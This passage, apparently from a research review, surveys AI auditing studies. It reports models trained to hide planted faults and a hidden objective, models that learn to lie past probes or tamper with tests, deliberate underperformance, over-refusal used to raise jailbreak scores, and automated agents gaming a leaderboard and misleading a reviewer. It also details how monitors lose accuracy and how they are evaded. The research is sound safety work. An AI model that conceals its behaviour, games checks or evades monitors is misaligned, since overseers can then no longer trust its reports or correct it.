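Averaged over the different sets of tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group, the document-trained models that had learned to imitate clean answers. It succeeded in 22.2% of runs on the hardest group, the transcript-trained models that had been trained with the penalty. The 29-point gap does not isolate the effect of the penalty, because the researchers also planted the behaviour differently in the two groups.

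Comparisons that hold the planting method constant give much smaller differences. With chat alone, and with both planting methods taken together, the agent found the behaviour in about 37% of runs on models trained by imitation and about 34% on models trained with the penalty. The rate would drop by roughly the same three points if the agent went from always finding the behaviour in one of 28 models to never finding it. With the best tool for document-trained models, success fell from 86.6% to 82.6%, or nine fewer successes in 224 runs.

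All of these targets had received some training against confession, and AuditBench's audit results include no models without it. The comparisons therefore show only how much more the harsher version hindered the auditor than the milder one did. The full effect of the training could be larger.

The penalty greatly reduced confessions but did little to hurt the chat-only agent's performance, probably because an investigator can notice flattery without a confession. The agent reliably found flattery, self-promotion and emotional bonding through ordinary conversation, because the targets kept displaying them. It mostly missed behaviours that need a particular setting, which it seldom happened to create. Training a model not to talk about its behaviour makes little difference to whether the agent finds either kind.

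This limits what we can conclude from AuditBench about training on an audit such as Petri's. Petri's judge scores the target's behavior, so training on that score would put pressure on the evidence that AuditBench's training left in place. That could weaken the audit more than AuditBench's training did, or it could improve the behavior itself.

The models may be unrepresentative in other ways. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that they planted each behaviour with narrow, explicit training, which tends to change a small, recognisable part of a model's internals. A fault that developed over months of varied training could be more diffuse and harder to find. On the other hand, few developers would deliberately train a model to deny its faults under questioning. The main results also come from a single base model, and a more capable investigator than Haiku might have done better on all four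 groups.

### Which tools kept their value

The most successful tools worked by taking the target out of its role as an assistant. One, text completion, gives the target plain text to continue, without chat formatting. Another, user sampling, has it write the user's side of a conversation. The agent used both poorly on its own, typically trying user sampling five or ten times before returning to ordinary questions. The researchers built "scaffolded" versions, in which a helper model writes up to 100 varied prompts, runs them all and gives the agent the results.

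Scaffolded text completion produced the 86.6% and 82.6% on document-trained models. It suits these models because continuing a document is close to what they did when they learned their behaviours. A tool can therefore remain mostly effective after anti-confession training if it relies on something the training barely changed. But the same result is a reason for developers to be cautious about relying on scaffolded text completion for models whose faults came from something other than documents.

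User sampling, in which the target writes the user's lines, worked well on the model that praises Anthropic's researchers. The agent rarely found this behaviour by chatting, because it had no reason to claim that it worked at Anthropic. With user sampling, the target often invented users who said they worked there. The agent tried the same claim, saw the change in tone and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on a document-trained model and in all 16 on a transcript-trained one.

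Tools that read or alter a model's internal activations did less well. The strongest was the activation oracle, a language model trained to describe what another model's activations represent. On document-trained models that had learned by imitation, it beat plain chat for eight of the 14 behaviours. For the model that opposes AI regulation, the agent never found the behaviour through plain chat but found it in 14 of 16 runs with the oracle. It succeeded in three runs with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into features that researchers can label, and in five with steering, which changes the activations to push the target towards confessing. With scaffolded user sampling, which needs no access to the activations, it succeeded in all 16.

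These internal tools helped less on transcript-trained models and on models trained with the penalty. In the hardest group, which had both kinds of training, the agent often did worse with extra tools than with chat alone. One version of steering made the target confess to faults it did not have, and the agent wasted time investigating them.

The loss on penalised models looks like spillover, a change in one detector's readings caused by training against another. The researchers trained the models only against questioning and never rewarded them for fooling an activation oracle. One possible explanation is that the oracle and the autoencoder read the target's activations while it processed 50 prompts designed to draw out hidden behaviour. Those prompts resemble the questions the target had learned to deflect, so the training may have altered the activations these tools read.

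A less worrying explanation is that the researchers tuned their tools on 12 of the AuditBench models, all of which had learned by imitation. Those tools could be expected to work less well on the penalised models even if no relevant information had disappeared. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations. That would require internal tools tuned equally on both kinds of target.

Even a good tool can fail to help if the agent misinterprets its output. For the model that hard-codes test cases, the autoencoder picked out features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which were a strong hint. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the "tool-to-agent gap". Because of this gap, a low success rate may reflect a weak investigator as much as a well-hidden fault.

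AuditBench also gave the agent the results of Petri audits run from 106 standard seed instructions. The agent's overall success was about the same as with chat alone, but it found different behaviours. It did better on those that build up over a conversation, such as growing cheerfulness or a habit of deferring to users who are wrong. But it relied so heavily on Petri's summaries that it missed behaviours it would otherwise have found. Most of the standard seeds concern sabotage, which has little to do with the behaviours on AuditBench's list, so this is a poor test of how well Petri would work with seeds written for those behaviours.

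### The game with a hidden objective

AuditBench grew partly out of an auditing game that Anthropic's researchers held in 2025, in which four teams of people investigated a model with a secret objective. Three teams found the objective. Anthropic later used the same model as a target for its goal-hunting agent.

The objective concerned reward models, the preference models used in reinforcement learning. The researchers had trained their model on invented documents describing 52 odd biases that reward models supposedly share. One was a liking for chocolate in recipes, whether or not it belongs in the dish. Further training taught the model to exploit these supposed biases and keep quiet about it, which gave it dozens of strange habits that all serve the same purpose.

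Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model on Llama 3.3 70B so that anyone could study it. They trained it on the invented documents, then used preference training to favour responses that exploited more of the biases. They left five biases out of the preference training, but the model came to exploit those more often as well, so it had evidently learned something broader than the individual biases it was trained to exploit. A further test, which described new biases in news articles in the prompt, gave weaker support for this. The replica was only slightly more likely to act on a bias if the article attributed it to a reward model, and the difference could have been due to chance.

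Before the final stage of training, an automated questioner could get the replica to reveal its objective. In that stage, the researchers trained the replica to prefer answers that hid the objective over ones that revealed it. Confessions dropped to nearly zero, even when the questioner already had the objective and asked about particular biases, but the replica still exploited those biases as often as before.

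The model also concealed its objective under kinds of questioning not used in that training. Two methods that take the model out of its assistant role had exposed the objective at the earlier stages, but both now failed almost completely. In the original game, they had still produced relevant information in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples.

This result seems at odds with AuditBench, where scaffolded text completion remained very effective on document-trained models. Part of the difference may come from how the two studies measured success. In the replication, researchers counted how many of 100 attempts per method produced a completion that mentioned reward models. In AuditBench, an agent could test a vague hint from a completion in conversation and reach the answer even if no completion had stated it explicitly.

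The replica was also unusually well suited to learning concealment. One of the 52 invented biases was that reward models give very low scores to any response that admits to flaws in a model's training. The replica's objective therefore already called for hiding that objective, and the last stage of training reinforced the habit. It might be harder to train a model to hide faults that have no such connection with secrecy.

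One sign of the objective remained inside the model. Using a sparse autoencoder that other researchers had trained on ordinary Llama, Sheshadri and colleagues found a feature that became active just where the replica applied a bias, such as where it recommended a film nobody had asked about or wrote a whole number with a needless decimal point. The feature was also active on the invented documents. But in ordinary Llama it is active mostly on text about chemistry and technology, and somewhat on text about machine learning. The researchers also knew the objective when they found the feature. They did not run a new auditing game, and they say they are unsure whether the feature would have helped a team that did not know the objective at the start.

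### Getting a concealing model to report on itself

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, found that much of what a model could report about its behaviour can be recovered after anti-confession training, so the training does not fully erase it. They made about 600 copies of Llama with known behaviours and trained one small set of add-on weights that caused any of these copies to describe its own behaviour. They then attached the same weights to models that had not been used to train them.

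On AuditBench, an agent with this tool succeeded in 59% of runs, compared with 53% for the next-best tool in their comparison and 44% for the best earlier tool that uses a model's internals. The add-on got 50 of the 56 models to describe themselves correctly at least some of the time. Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026), in *WaXup*, later raised the rate of correct descriptions by 4.7 percentage points by also using blends of the example models to train the add-on.

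The replica of the hidden-objective model was more resistant. When Shenoy and colleagues asked it 100 general questions, it reported two of its 52 biases without the add-on and 16 with it. None of its answers mentioned that it was trying to get high scores from a reward model. A developer who saw only those answers might train away the 16 biases one at a time and leave the underlying objective in place.

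The reports also include false alarms. Shenoy and colleagues tried the add-on on two models that the UK's AI Security Institute had used in another auditing game. The models deliberately underperformed, and ten detection methods had failed to identify them reliably. With the add-on, the two models described some form of deliberate underperformance in 33% of their responses. Comparable AuditBench models without this behaviour did so in 15.8%. The difference is useful to an auditor who has other models for comparison, but a single report of underperformance would be weak evidence.

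The method works best when the auditor has a copy of the model from before the fault appeared. Shenoy and colleagues tested this with two AuditBench behaviours. The model described the fault in 22% to 26% of responses when they had trained the add-on before the fault entered the model, and in 8% to 10% when they had trained it on a model that already had the fault. A developer that keeps earlier versions of its models could use one from before the suspect training, if it knew roughly when the fault began.

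## Training studies that kept the audit out of training

AuditBench kept each behaviour and suppressed the evidence of it. Developers normally want to remove the behaviour, and they need to know whether a repair that improves results on some tests also improves results on an audit not used in the repair. It may not, since Kutasov and colleagues found that training on scenes resembling their tests barely changed the results of their held-out audits. In August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) reported a more encouraging result for ten common failures.

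### How the agents searched for repairs

For each failure, five AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the research literature, proposed ways to train a small open model and tested them for up to 48 hours. Each attempt could use one GPU for about half an hour. The agents shared a leaderboard of results and could build on one another's code.

Deception here means stating something the model knows to be false when a user applies pressure. For example, Google's Gemma-2-2B knows that the capital of Australia is Canberra, but it may say Sydney if the user asks it to continue a document that makes that claim. The best repair method trained the model to give the same answer under pressure that it had given to the plain question. The training data also included passages in which the planted statement was true, so the model could not succeed by contradicting whatever it read.

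Chen and colleagues forbade the agents to copy answers from a stronger model or train on benchmark data, and a monitoring model read the code for each attempt before it ran. The agents knew which benchmarks they would face and how the untrained model had scored, but they never saw the test questions. They used the scores only to choose what to try next, not as rewards in training. The optimization against the benchmarks therefore came from repeated selection, over more than 150 attempts for nine of the ten failures.

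### A score that rewards broad improvement

The agents tried to improve three to five benchmarks at once. For each one, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the training had closed:

share closed = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

Suppose a model scores 0.5, 0.6 and 0.2 on three tests of sycophancy before training, and 0.8, 0.8 and 0.4 afterwards. Training has closed 60%, 50% and 25% of the gaps to a perfect score of 1. The agents' overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, which here is the cube root of 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.25, or about 0.42, so the method scores 42%.

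If the third benchmark had stayed at 0.2, an ordinary average would still give the method 37%, but the geometric mean would give it 0% because one of the numbers being multiplied is zero. Chen and colleagues also gave a zero to any method that made a benchmark worse. An agent therefore gained nothing from a trick that improved one benchmark unless it also improved all the others.

The rule also means that a poor result on one benchmark can greatly lower the overall score. The best method for sycophancy closed 68% of the gap on a benchmark of feedback to users and 33% on one about personal disputes, but its overall score was only 26%. These figures imply that it closed less than a tenth of the gap on the remaining benchmark.

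### Which tests the agents could aim at

For each failure, Chen and colleagues kept another benchmark hidden from the agents. It measured the same failure in a different setting, and they used it to choose one method from the top of the leaderboard. They then audited that method with Petri and made no choices based on the audit.

The held-out benchmark was a validation set, and Petri was a test set, used only to measure the result. Luck partly decides which method wins on the held-out benchmark, so the winner's score there is likely to be slightly too good. The Petri score does not have that bias. To avoid this bias in the held-out results they reported, Chen and colleagues used the method that led the leaderboard, whether or not it did best on the held-out benchmark.

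In these audits, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both investigator and judge. The investigator followed a seed instruction to invent a new scenario that would bring out the failure, and the judge scored the worst conduct in the conversation from 1 to 10, where lower is safer. The audits shared no scenarios with the benchmarks but tested for the same behaviour, so they probably would not have shown whether a repair that reduced flattery also made the model more secretive about something else.

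### What improved

The leading methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap on the benchmarks the agents were trying to improve. On the held-out benchmark, they beat the untrained model for all ten failures.

| Failure | Gap closed on the agents' benchmarks | What the held-out benchmark tested |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking: exploiting a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants | 96% | Choices between points and ethics in text adventures |
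| Deception: stating a known falsehood under pressure | 82% | Other incentives to deceive |
| Prompt injection: obeying instructions hidden in data | 79% | An agent using tools |
| Jailbreaks: helping with a harmful request that is disguised | 67% | A different family of disguises |
| Social bias: letting a person's group shape what the model writes | 60% | Scenes with two people and new occupations |
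| Privacy violation: revealing or using personal information improperly | 57% | Cases under a different regulation, the GDPR |
| Power seeking: harmful or covert acts to gain an advantage | 41% | Text adventures outside the agents' set |
| Hallucination: claims that a source does not support | 40% | Checking summaries for consistency |
| Concealing uncertainty: confident answers without the knowledge | 39% | Science questions |
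| Sycophancy: giving in to a user's stated belief | 26% | Repeated pushback from the user |

The figures in the middle column somewhat overstate how well the methods worked, because each is the best of many noisy measurements. The methods also made the models worse at following detailed instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The check meant to reject damaged models used samples of a few hundred questions, so it could reliably catch only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

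The Petri audits ran for one, three or five turns. Chen and colleagues report that the trained model did better than the untrained one for almost every failure and length of conversation. They describe its scores as at or below the untrained model's throughout, so in the exceptions it seems to have done no better, rather than worse. They also applied the training methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger and got similar results.

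They give exact audit scores for two failures, both from three-turn conversations. The score fell from 8.7 to 2.1 for prompt injection, but only from 7.5 to 5.7 for deception. The two repairs had done about equally well on the benchmarks, closing 79% and 82% of the gap. If 1 is the best possible audit score, the prompt-injection repair closed 86% of the gap in the audit and the deception repair closed 28%. The scales are not strictly comparable, since the judge scores only the worst moment of each conversation, but a developer who looked only at the benchmarks would have thought the deception problem was much closer to solved than it was.

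### Where the benchmarks and the audit disagreed

Chen and colleagues also audited weaker methods for these two failures, to see whether methods with better benchmark scores also did better in the audit. Audit scores improved mainly between the bottom and the middle of the benchmark ranking. For prompt injection, a method near the bottom scored 7.8 in the audit, one near the middle scored 2.5, and the winner was only slightly better at 2.1. For deception, the method near the middle scored 5.4 and the winner 5.7, a difference well within the margin of error. The worst deception method scored 8.1, significantly worse than no training, although it had slightly improved every benchmark.

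The second half of the rise in benchmark scores therefore brought almost no measurable gain in the audit. The agents may have already learned all they could about the wider failure from those benchmarks, so that further progress was specific to the tests. Chen and colleagues suggest two other explanations: models this small may have little room left to improve, or the gains may continue too slowly to detect with four audited methods per failure. Their data can't distinguish among the three.

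A side experiment gives clearer evidence that the audit measured something the benchmarks did not. Chen and colleagues reran the search on two failures, this time letting the agents train only with methods that another model judged surprising. For sycophancy, the best surprising method closed 34% of the benchmark gap, against 23% for the ordinary search, but in the Petri audit it did worse than the ordinary method and barely better than the untrained model. For power seeking, both searches closed 41% of the gap, but the surprising method was far safer in the audit.

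Developers should worry about the sycophancy result. The method improved scores on three tests of flattery, but most of the flattery that an investigator could bring out in conversation remained. This discrepancy was visible because Chen and colleagues had kept the audit out of the search.

### Why the number of benchmarks mattered

Chen and colleagues tested whether using several benchmarks explained the gains elsewhere by giving one team of agents a single benchmark for prompt injection. The team's best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. On two others that the team had not been trying to improve, the method closed 2% of one gap and widened the other by 12%.

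Yet the same method closed 69% of the gap on the held-out benchmark. A developer with only that check would have concluded that the repair worked well in general, but two other tests of the same failure showed almost no benefit. A held-out check can be misleading if it is sensitive to the same things as the test that guided the training.

Chen and colleagues ran three teams of eight agents on jailbreaks and gave each team a different benchmark. The typical agent's best method closed 69%, 24% or 79% of the gap, depending on the benchmark, but on tests the teams had not seen, the average change was within 0.03 points of zero on a 0-to-1 scale. The agents also found that a model can score well on jailbreak tests by refusing more. A separate check rejected methods that made models refuse harmless requests. On two of the benchmarks, the rejected methods closed more than twice as much of the gap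 as the accepted ones. In the worst case, a model helped with only 6% of harmless requests.

This may partly explain why the result differed from that of Kutasov and colleagues. Kutasov and colleagues trained on many variations of one kind of scene, while Chen and colleagues' agents had to satisfy several different kinds of tests at once. The two experiments differ in too many other ways, including the models and the failures, for the comparison to settle the question.

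Some agents tried to get a better score without a better method. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 attempts (2.4%) as cheating, and Chen and colleagues excluded them. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. Other agents built training data to imitate a benchmark or misled the reviewer about what they were doing. Only one flagged attempt, a lucky resubmission, reached the top three of its leaderboard. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its reasoning, but it warns that later models may not.

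### Small models with nothing to hide

The target models had between 2 and 7 billion parameters, far fewer than the most advanced systems have. Models of that size may be unable to learn a convincing disguise in half an hour of training, in which case honest improvement was the easiest way to score better. The published reply to MacDermott gave the same reason for expecting training on a test to do less harm while a model is still weak.

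Chen and colleagues also chose failures that public benchmarks already measured and that the target models showed often enough to leave room for improvement. They acknowledge that their approach provides no target when a failure is new or very rare. Unlike the replica of Anthropic's hidden-objective model, whose objective favoured secrecy, the target models had no earlier training that encouraged them to conceal these failures.

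Only two of the 1,601 repair methods relied mainly on reinforcement learning, the riskiest way to use an audit in training, because the agents had so little computing time for each attempt. Most trained the target to imitate chosen responses or to prefer them to others. The results therefore provide very little evidence about what would happen if a judge's score became the reward over thousands of conversations. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

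The study also had no planted behaviours with which to measure Petri's sensitivity before and after training. A fall in the audit score is good evidence of improvement because the training did not use the audit. But spillover from the benchmarks to the audit remains possible, and only a separate test of the audit's sensitivity could rule it out.

### A larger model, with the audit as the goal

Chen and colleagues also tried the approach on a much more capable model, but without keeping the audit separate from training. They had Claude Sonnet 5 repair an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which is slightly more capable than Sonnet 5. This version had received some training on examples of good conduct, but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours, and the best one closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score across ten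 failures. The released Opus 4.8 reached 72%.

The winning set contained about 2,400 examples. Anthropic calls it roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure, but that procedure has to prepare a model for far more than these ten failures.

The score in this trial came from a Petri audit. The agent saw the results, adjusted its data and tried again, so the 65% is the best of more than 50 attempts at that audit. Chen and colleagues report no separate audit of the winning version. If Anthropic did not tune the released model to the same audit, the comparison between 65% and 72% is biased in favour of the agent's version. The trial shows that an AI agent can raise a strong model's audit score quickly and cheaply, but not how much of the improvement would appear in an audit the agent had not seen.

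They rejected any version that showed more signs of recognising a test, refused more harmless requests or became significantly worse on any of the ten failures. Two longer runs with the same design show why the check on refusals was necessary. In each run, a separate group of twelve agents spent a week improving an open model, one with 32 billion parameters and the other with 72 billion.

On the 32-billion-parameter model, the best version that passed all the checks scored 22%. Another version scored 48% but failed because it had become too ready to refuse. Of the 73 versions that failed the checks, 69 had this fault. A developer who relied only on the audit score would have released one of them.

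Both accepted winners barely passed the check on refusals, which rejected a model only if its refusals exceeded the untrained model's by more than the margin of error. Their measured refusals were a few hundredths of a point above the untrained model's on a scale from 1 to 10. This could happen without the agents aiming for it, because the highest-scoring of hundreds of versions tend to be those that use up whatever tolerance a check allows. A developer who selects hard on an audit score is therefore also selecting for models that only just pass the accompanying checks.

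### Auditing Claude against its constitution

Another study used Petri to test seven models, already fully trained by their developers, against Claude's constitution, a document of about 30,000 words in which Anthropic sets out how its models should behave. Researchers outside Anthropic's training process broke the document down into 205 testable rules, and an investigator tried to make each model violate them in conversations of up to 30 turns. Another model reviewed the transcripts the judge had flagged and confirmed or dismissed each violation.

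The researchers understood that Anthropic began its special training on the constitution with Claude Opus 4.5. Their results were as follows.

| Model | Special training on the constitution | Confirmed violations | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Yes | 4 of 205 | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Yes | 7 of 238 | 2.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Yes | 9 of 204 | 4.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | No | 15 of 205 | 7.3% |
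| Gemini 3 Pro | No | 33 of 267 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No | 30 of 200 | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | No | 31 of 207 | 15.0% |

All three models with the special training did better than all four without it. But the largest fall between Claude models, from 15.0% to 7.3%, came before that training began. The next change, from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5, was six violations in about 200 conversations, which could easily be due to chance. The researchers concluded that Anthropic can teach a model a complex set of traits, but did not claim that the special training was responsible.

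OpenAI's models improved similarly when the researchers tested them against OpenAI's own published rules. The violation rate fell from 11.7% for GPT-4o to 5.1% for GPT-5 and 3.6% for GPT-5.2. This makes it more likely that better training in general explains much of the progress at both companies.

Anthropic could not have trained on the particular conversations in the researchers' audit, but it did use similar audits in developing these models. It used earlier auditing agents to evaluate Claude 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for scheming and self-preservation, among other things, and some findings, such as the fentanyl orders, led to changes in training. The study does not establish whether Anthropic also used such audits to choose between versions of the later models, or trained on their findings. If it did either, some of the fall from 7.3% to 2.0% could be because the models were fitted to this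 kind of audit.

A second set of results gives a hint of this. The researchers also tested 55 of the most important rules with SURF, a tool that searches for single prompts that reliably make a model misbehave. It found 101 violations by Sonnet 4.5 and 106 by Sonnet 4.6, even though Petri had found the newer model much safer. Most of Sonnet 4.6's violations were invented data, such as precise statistics from studies the user had never supplied.

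The two results do not necessarily conflict. SURF concentrates on whichever weakness is easiest to exploit, so its totals do not measure how often a model misbehaves. The weaknesses had also changed from Sonnet 4.5, whose violations were mostly needless refusals and one-sided political answers. Petri's long conversations are better suited to finding whether a model gives way under pressure than whether it makes up a number in its first reply. To learn whether Sonnet 4.6 invents data more often than Sonnet 4.5, the researchers would have to give both models the same fixed set of prompts and compare the rates.

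## Experiments that trained models against other detectors

Chen and colleagues did not settle what happens when a detector's verdict is used as the training reward. Other researchers have tested this directly with detectors simpler than an investigator agent. Some used a probe, which reads a model's internal activations, and others used a language model that reads a single answer.

These experiments are relevant to audits because the judge, like these detectors, scores a finished text, and a model trained against it can learn to exploit its errors.

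The analogy is weaker for the investigator. A fixed detector scores whatever text it receives, while an investigator chooses its next question after seeing the last answer. In the poetry audit, the investigator can follow up on a vague answer about the poems, and the target faces a somewhat different conversation each time, so a trick that works once may fail later. But the target's replies also influence what the investigator asks, and reinforcement learning could favour replies that happen to lead it towards harmless subjects, a weakness that fixed detectors don't have. The results below are therefore a better guide to how training affects a judge than to how it affects an investigator.

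### When training against a lie detector produced honesty

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025), of the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, trained models against a probe that detects lies. They built a set of about 65,000 examples, each with a truthful and a deceptive response to the same question. In one example, an app has recommended age-inappropriate content to children, and the company's chief financial officer asks it whether anything unusual has happened recently. The truthful response reports the incident and the deceptive one denies it. The system prompt contains the facts, so it is clear which response is the lie.

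Cundy and Gleave imagined a company with two kinds of labellers. Cheap labellers prefer a lie to the truth if they don't recognise it as a lie. Expensive labellers always recognise lies, but they review only the responses that the probe flags. Cundy and Gleave simulated both kinds with fixed rewards of 2 for an undetected lie, 1 for the truth and −1 for a detected lie. A model therefore earned the most reward by lying without triggering the probe.

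A model that lied without knowing which lies the probe would miss would earn 2 − 3s on average, where s is the fraction of lies the probe catches. Honesty earns 1, so lying indiscriminately earns more only if the probe catches less than a third of lies. Against a probe that catches 57%, it earns about 0.3. If a model trained against such a probe ends up lying, it has probably found lies that the probe misses.

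Cundy and Gleave used these labels to train copies of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, in two ways. In reinforcement learning, a reward model trained on the labels scored the model's own responses, while preference training used only fixed pairs. They report the following lying rates for four models.

| Training | Probe's sensitivity | Responses that were lies |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original Llama) | – | 22% |
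| Reinforcement learning | 95% | 8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 57% | 93% |
| Preference training | About 80% | 15% |

With reinforcement learning, lying rose abruptly as the probe's sensitivity fell. Above 90% sensitivity, models of all three sizes tested were mostly honest. Below roughly 70%, the models lied in more than 85% of responses, and the probe used in training missed nearly all of those lies. With preference training, lying increased only gradually and stayed under 25% for realistic probes. Cundy and Gleave think the two methods differ because reinforcement learning lets the model explore and learn which of its own attempts earn a high reward, while preference training provides only one pair of responses per question, too little to learn why a lie succeeded.

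The third condition was how closely the model had to stay to an earlier, honest version of itself. Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for moving away from such a reference model:

return = reward − β × KL

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the trained model's probabilities for its responses differ from the reference model's, and β sets how heavily training penalizes that difference. With a probe of about 70% sensitivity, models trained with β below 0.05 gave undetected lies in about 90% of responses, and the lying rate fell towards zero as β rose. With a probe of about 90% sensitivity, β made much less difference. Using a high β as a safeguard may be hard in practice, because developers of reasoning models have been setting β lower and lower.

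The comparison with the original Llama makes the probe look slightly better than it is. Before either kind of training, Cundy and Gleave fine-tuned the model on the responses that the simulated labellers preferred. The model seldom lied after this step alone, so the step may account for some of the fall from 22% to 8%. Many of the original model's lies were also unusual, either because they were trivial or because the system prompt said that outsiders had taken control of the assistant and were forcing it to lie.

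The 70% and 90% figures are not general thresholds. When Cundy and Gleave used a better reward model, trained on the exact reward for every response, reinforcement learning needed a more sensitive probe to make the models honest. The models lied in about 90% of responses at 70% sensitivity and in about 25% at 88%. A system that learns more from each example can presumably find a detector's gaps even when there are fewer of them, which is a reason to expect trouble with larger models. The experiment also used a single dataset and trained the probe on the same kind of examples it later classified.

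These figures are not easy to compare with an audit's. The probe's sensitivity is the share of individual lies it detects, whereas Anthropic's probing agent was scored on whole models, and it found seven of ten planted behaviours after hundreds of conversations. An audit that catches 70% of faulty models may catch a far smaller share of bad responses, and that share matters more if each response is rewarded separately.

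False alarms may also affect how much the model lies. In the main experiment, the expensive labellers corrected them, so the model never lost reward for telling the truth. An automated judge's false alarms would change the reward directly. Cundy and Gleave tried a version in which every flagged response lost reward without review. Lying fell as the probe's sensitivity rose to 90%, then increased between 90% and 100%, where the probe also flagged many honest responses. They suggest that the false alarms gave the model extra information about what the probe reacts to. They call these results preliminary, and one model trained at 95% sensitivity lied significantly more than the others.

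### Why accuracy before training is a poor guide

Even an accurate detector can be unsafe to train against. Nanda, who had argued that researchers should measure the damage such training does, has since helped to test this. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, another small open model, on programming problems where it could tamper with the tests instead of solving the problem. They penalised the model whenever a probe or a language-model judge flagged an answer, and repeated each experiment ten times. The detectors were highly accurate before training, but most of the runs ended with a model that cheated.

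They then built artificial detectors by randomly reversing the correct verdict, 10% of the time for one detector and 30% for another. These suppressed cheating at least as well as real detectors of equal or higher accuracy. Because the errors were random, the model could not learn to cheat in ways that the detector was more likely to miss. Against the detector with 90% accuracy, the average reward was 0.8 for a cheat and about 1.25 for an honest attempt, even though the model solved only about 35% of the problems, so honest work remained the better choice. A real detector tends to make the same mistake on the same kind of answer, and reinforcement learning can train the model to give that kind of answer more often.

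Accuracy before training therefore measures how well a detector handles the untrained model's answers, which training then changes. More capable judges lost less of their accuracy during training than weaker ones. Reasoning before the verdict helped one judge and hurt another, so developers can't count on it as a remedy.

Cundy and Gleave's probe read the original model's activations, so their models could evade it only by changing what they wrote. Wong and colleagues' probes read the activations of the model being trained, and training changed those too. A probe trained on examples of cheating from three earlier runs suppressed cheating in new runs, but the activations still shifted away from what the probe could detect. This is close to what worried Schoen, because the tool for examining the behaviour became less reliable even though the behaviour was under control.

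Other results support Nanda's view that the danger depends on how hard it is to behave well. Adding easier problems reduced cheating, presumably because honest attempts succeeded more often. Frequent or heavy penalties suppressed more cheating, but models were also more likely to learn to evade them. Wong and colleagues used these lessons to build detectors for two other tasks. In one, a medical chat, the model could gain by agreeing with a patient's mistaken diagnosis. In the other, it wrote biographies that it could pad with invented facts. Some of these detectors brought misbehaviour down to its level before training. The medical chat most resembles an audit for sycophancy, though the model answers only once and never faces a second round of pressure.

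A developer also can't tell from the detector's own readings whether training has gone wrong. Zhou and Tao (2026), in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, trained Llama-3.1-8B on short programming problems, using two detectors that estimate how early in its reasoning a model settles on its answer. An early decision was suspicious because the usual cheat in these problems was available from the start. They ran the training three times with each detector, changing only the random seed. The median suspicion score at the end was zero in all six runs, but cheats made up 9% to 16% of the answers in three runs and 88% to 94% in the other three.

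Zhou and Tao told these runs apart by testing the code on hidden cases as a held-out check. They also trained against a probe that had passed their initial test. In that test they had read its score at the end of the code, but in training they read it later in the text, where it was almost zero from the first step. The probe therefore penalised practically nothing, and the models cheated in 95% to 97% of answers. This was a fault in the set-up, but anyone who checked only the probe's score would have thought the training had worked.

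The study is small and used a very low penalty for moving away from the original model. Zhou and Tao note that earlier work on the same task found that cheating and evasion were common at that setting, and that models were honest when both this penalty and the detector's penalty were higher. This agrees with Cundy and Gleave's results.

### Detectors that read the chain of thought

Much of the concern about training on detectors comes from an experiment that Baker and colleagues at OpenAI published in March 2025. A model trained against a chain-of-thought detector learned to hide its cheating from the detector. Avoiding this kind of training had become the industry's best practice by later that year, according to Anthropic's *Training fails to elicit subtle reasoning in current language models*. Anthropic also points out that the OpenAI result is limited because the cheats were simple. Reasoning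 about them probably didn't help the model much, so it lost little by leaving them out of its chain of thought.

Anthropic chose a task in which reasoning does help. It told Claude Sonnet 3.7 to solve programming problems while hiding a deliberate flaw in the code, and rewarded the model for getting the flaw past a detector. One version trained against a detector that saw only the code, and another against a detector that also saw the reasoning. Both learned to evade their detectors. A third version trained against both detectors at once, and either could flag an answer. This time, extra reasoning didn't improve the model's success.

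The combination worked because the two detectors had different weaknesses. The detector that saw everything had more information, but the model could persuade it that a flaw was harmless. The one that saw only the code was harder to persuade. This supports Subramani's advice to use varied detectors. It also suggests that a judge that reads the target's explanations should work alongside one that sees only what the target did.

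The training didn't make the model less willing to insert flaws, because the model was both told to insert them and rewarded for doing so. The experiment shows that one model failed to learn one skill when trained with several orders of magnitude less computing power than a company uses to train a commercial model. Anthropic says its results are not a significant argument against keeping such detectors out of training. Sonnet 3.7 is also several generations old now.

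Researchers had also found cases in which reinforcement learning left the chain of thought readable. In *Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain of Thought*, Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues (2026) proposed a way to predict the outcome before training. They divide the reward into a part that depends only on the final output and a part that depends only on the chain of thought. In their account, the outcome depends on whether the model can earn both and still describe its reasoning accurately.

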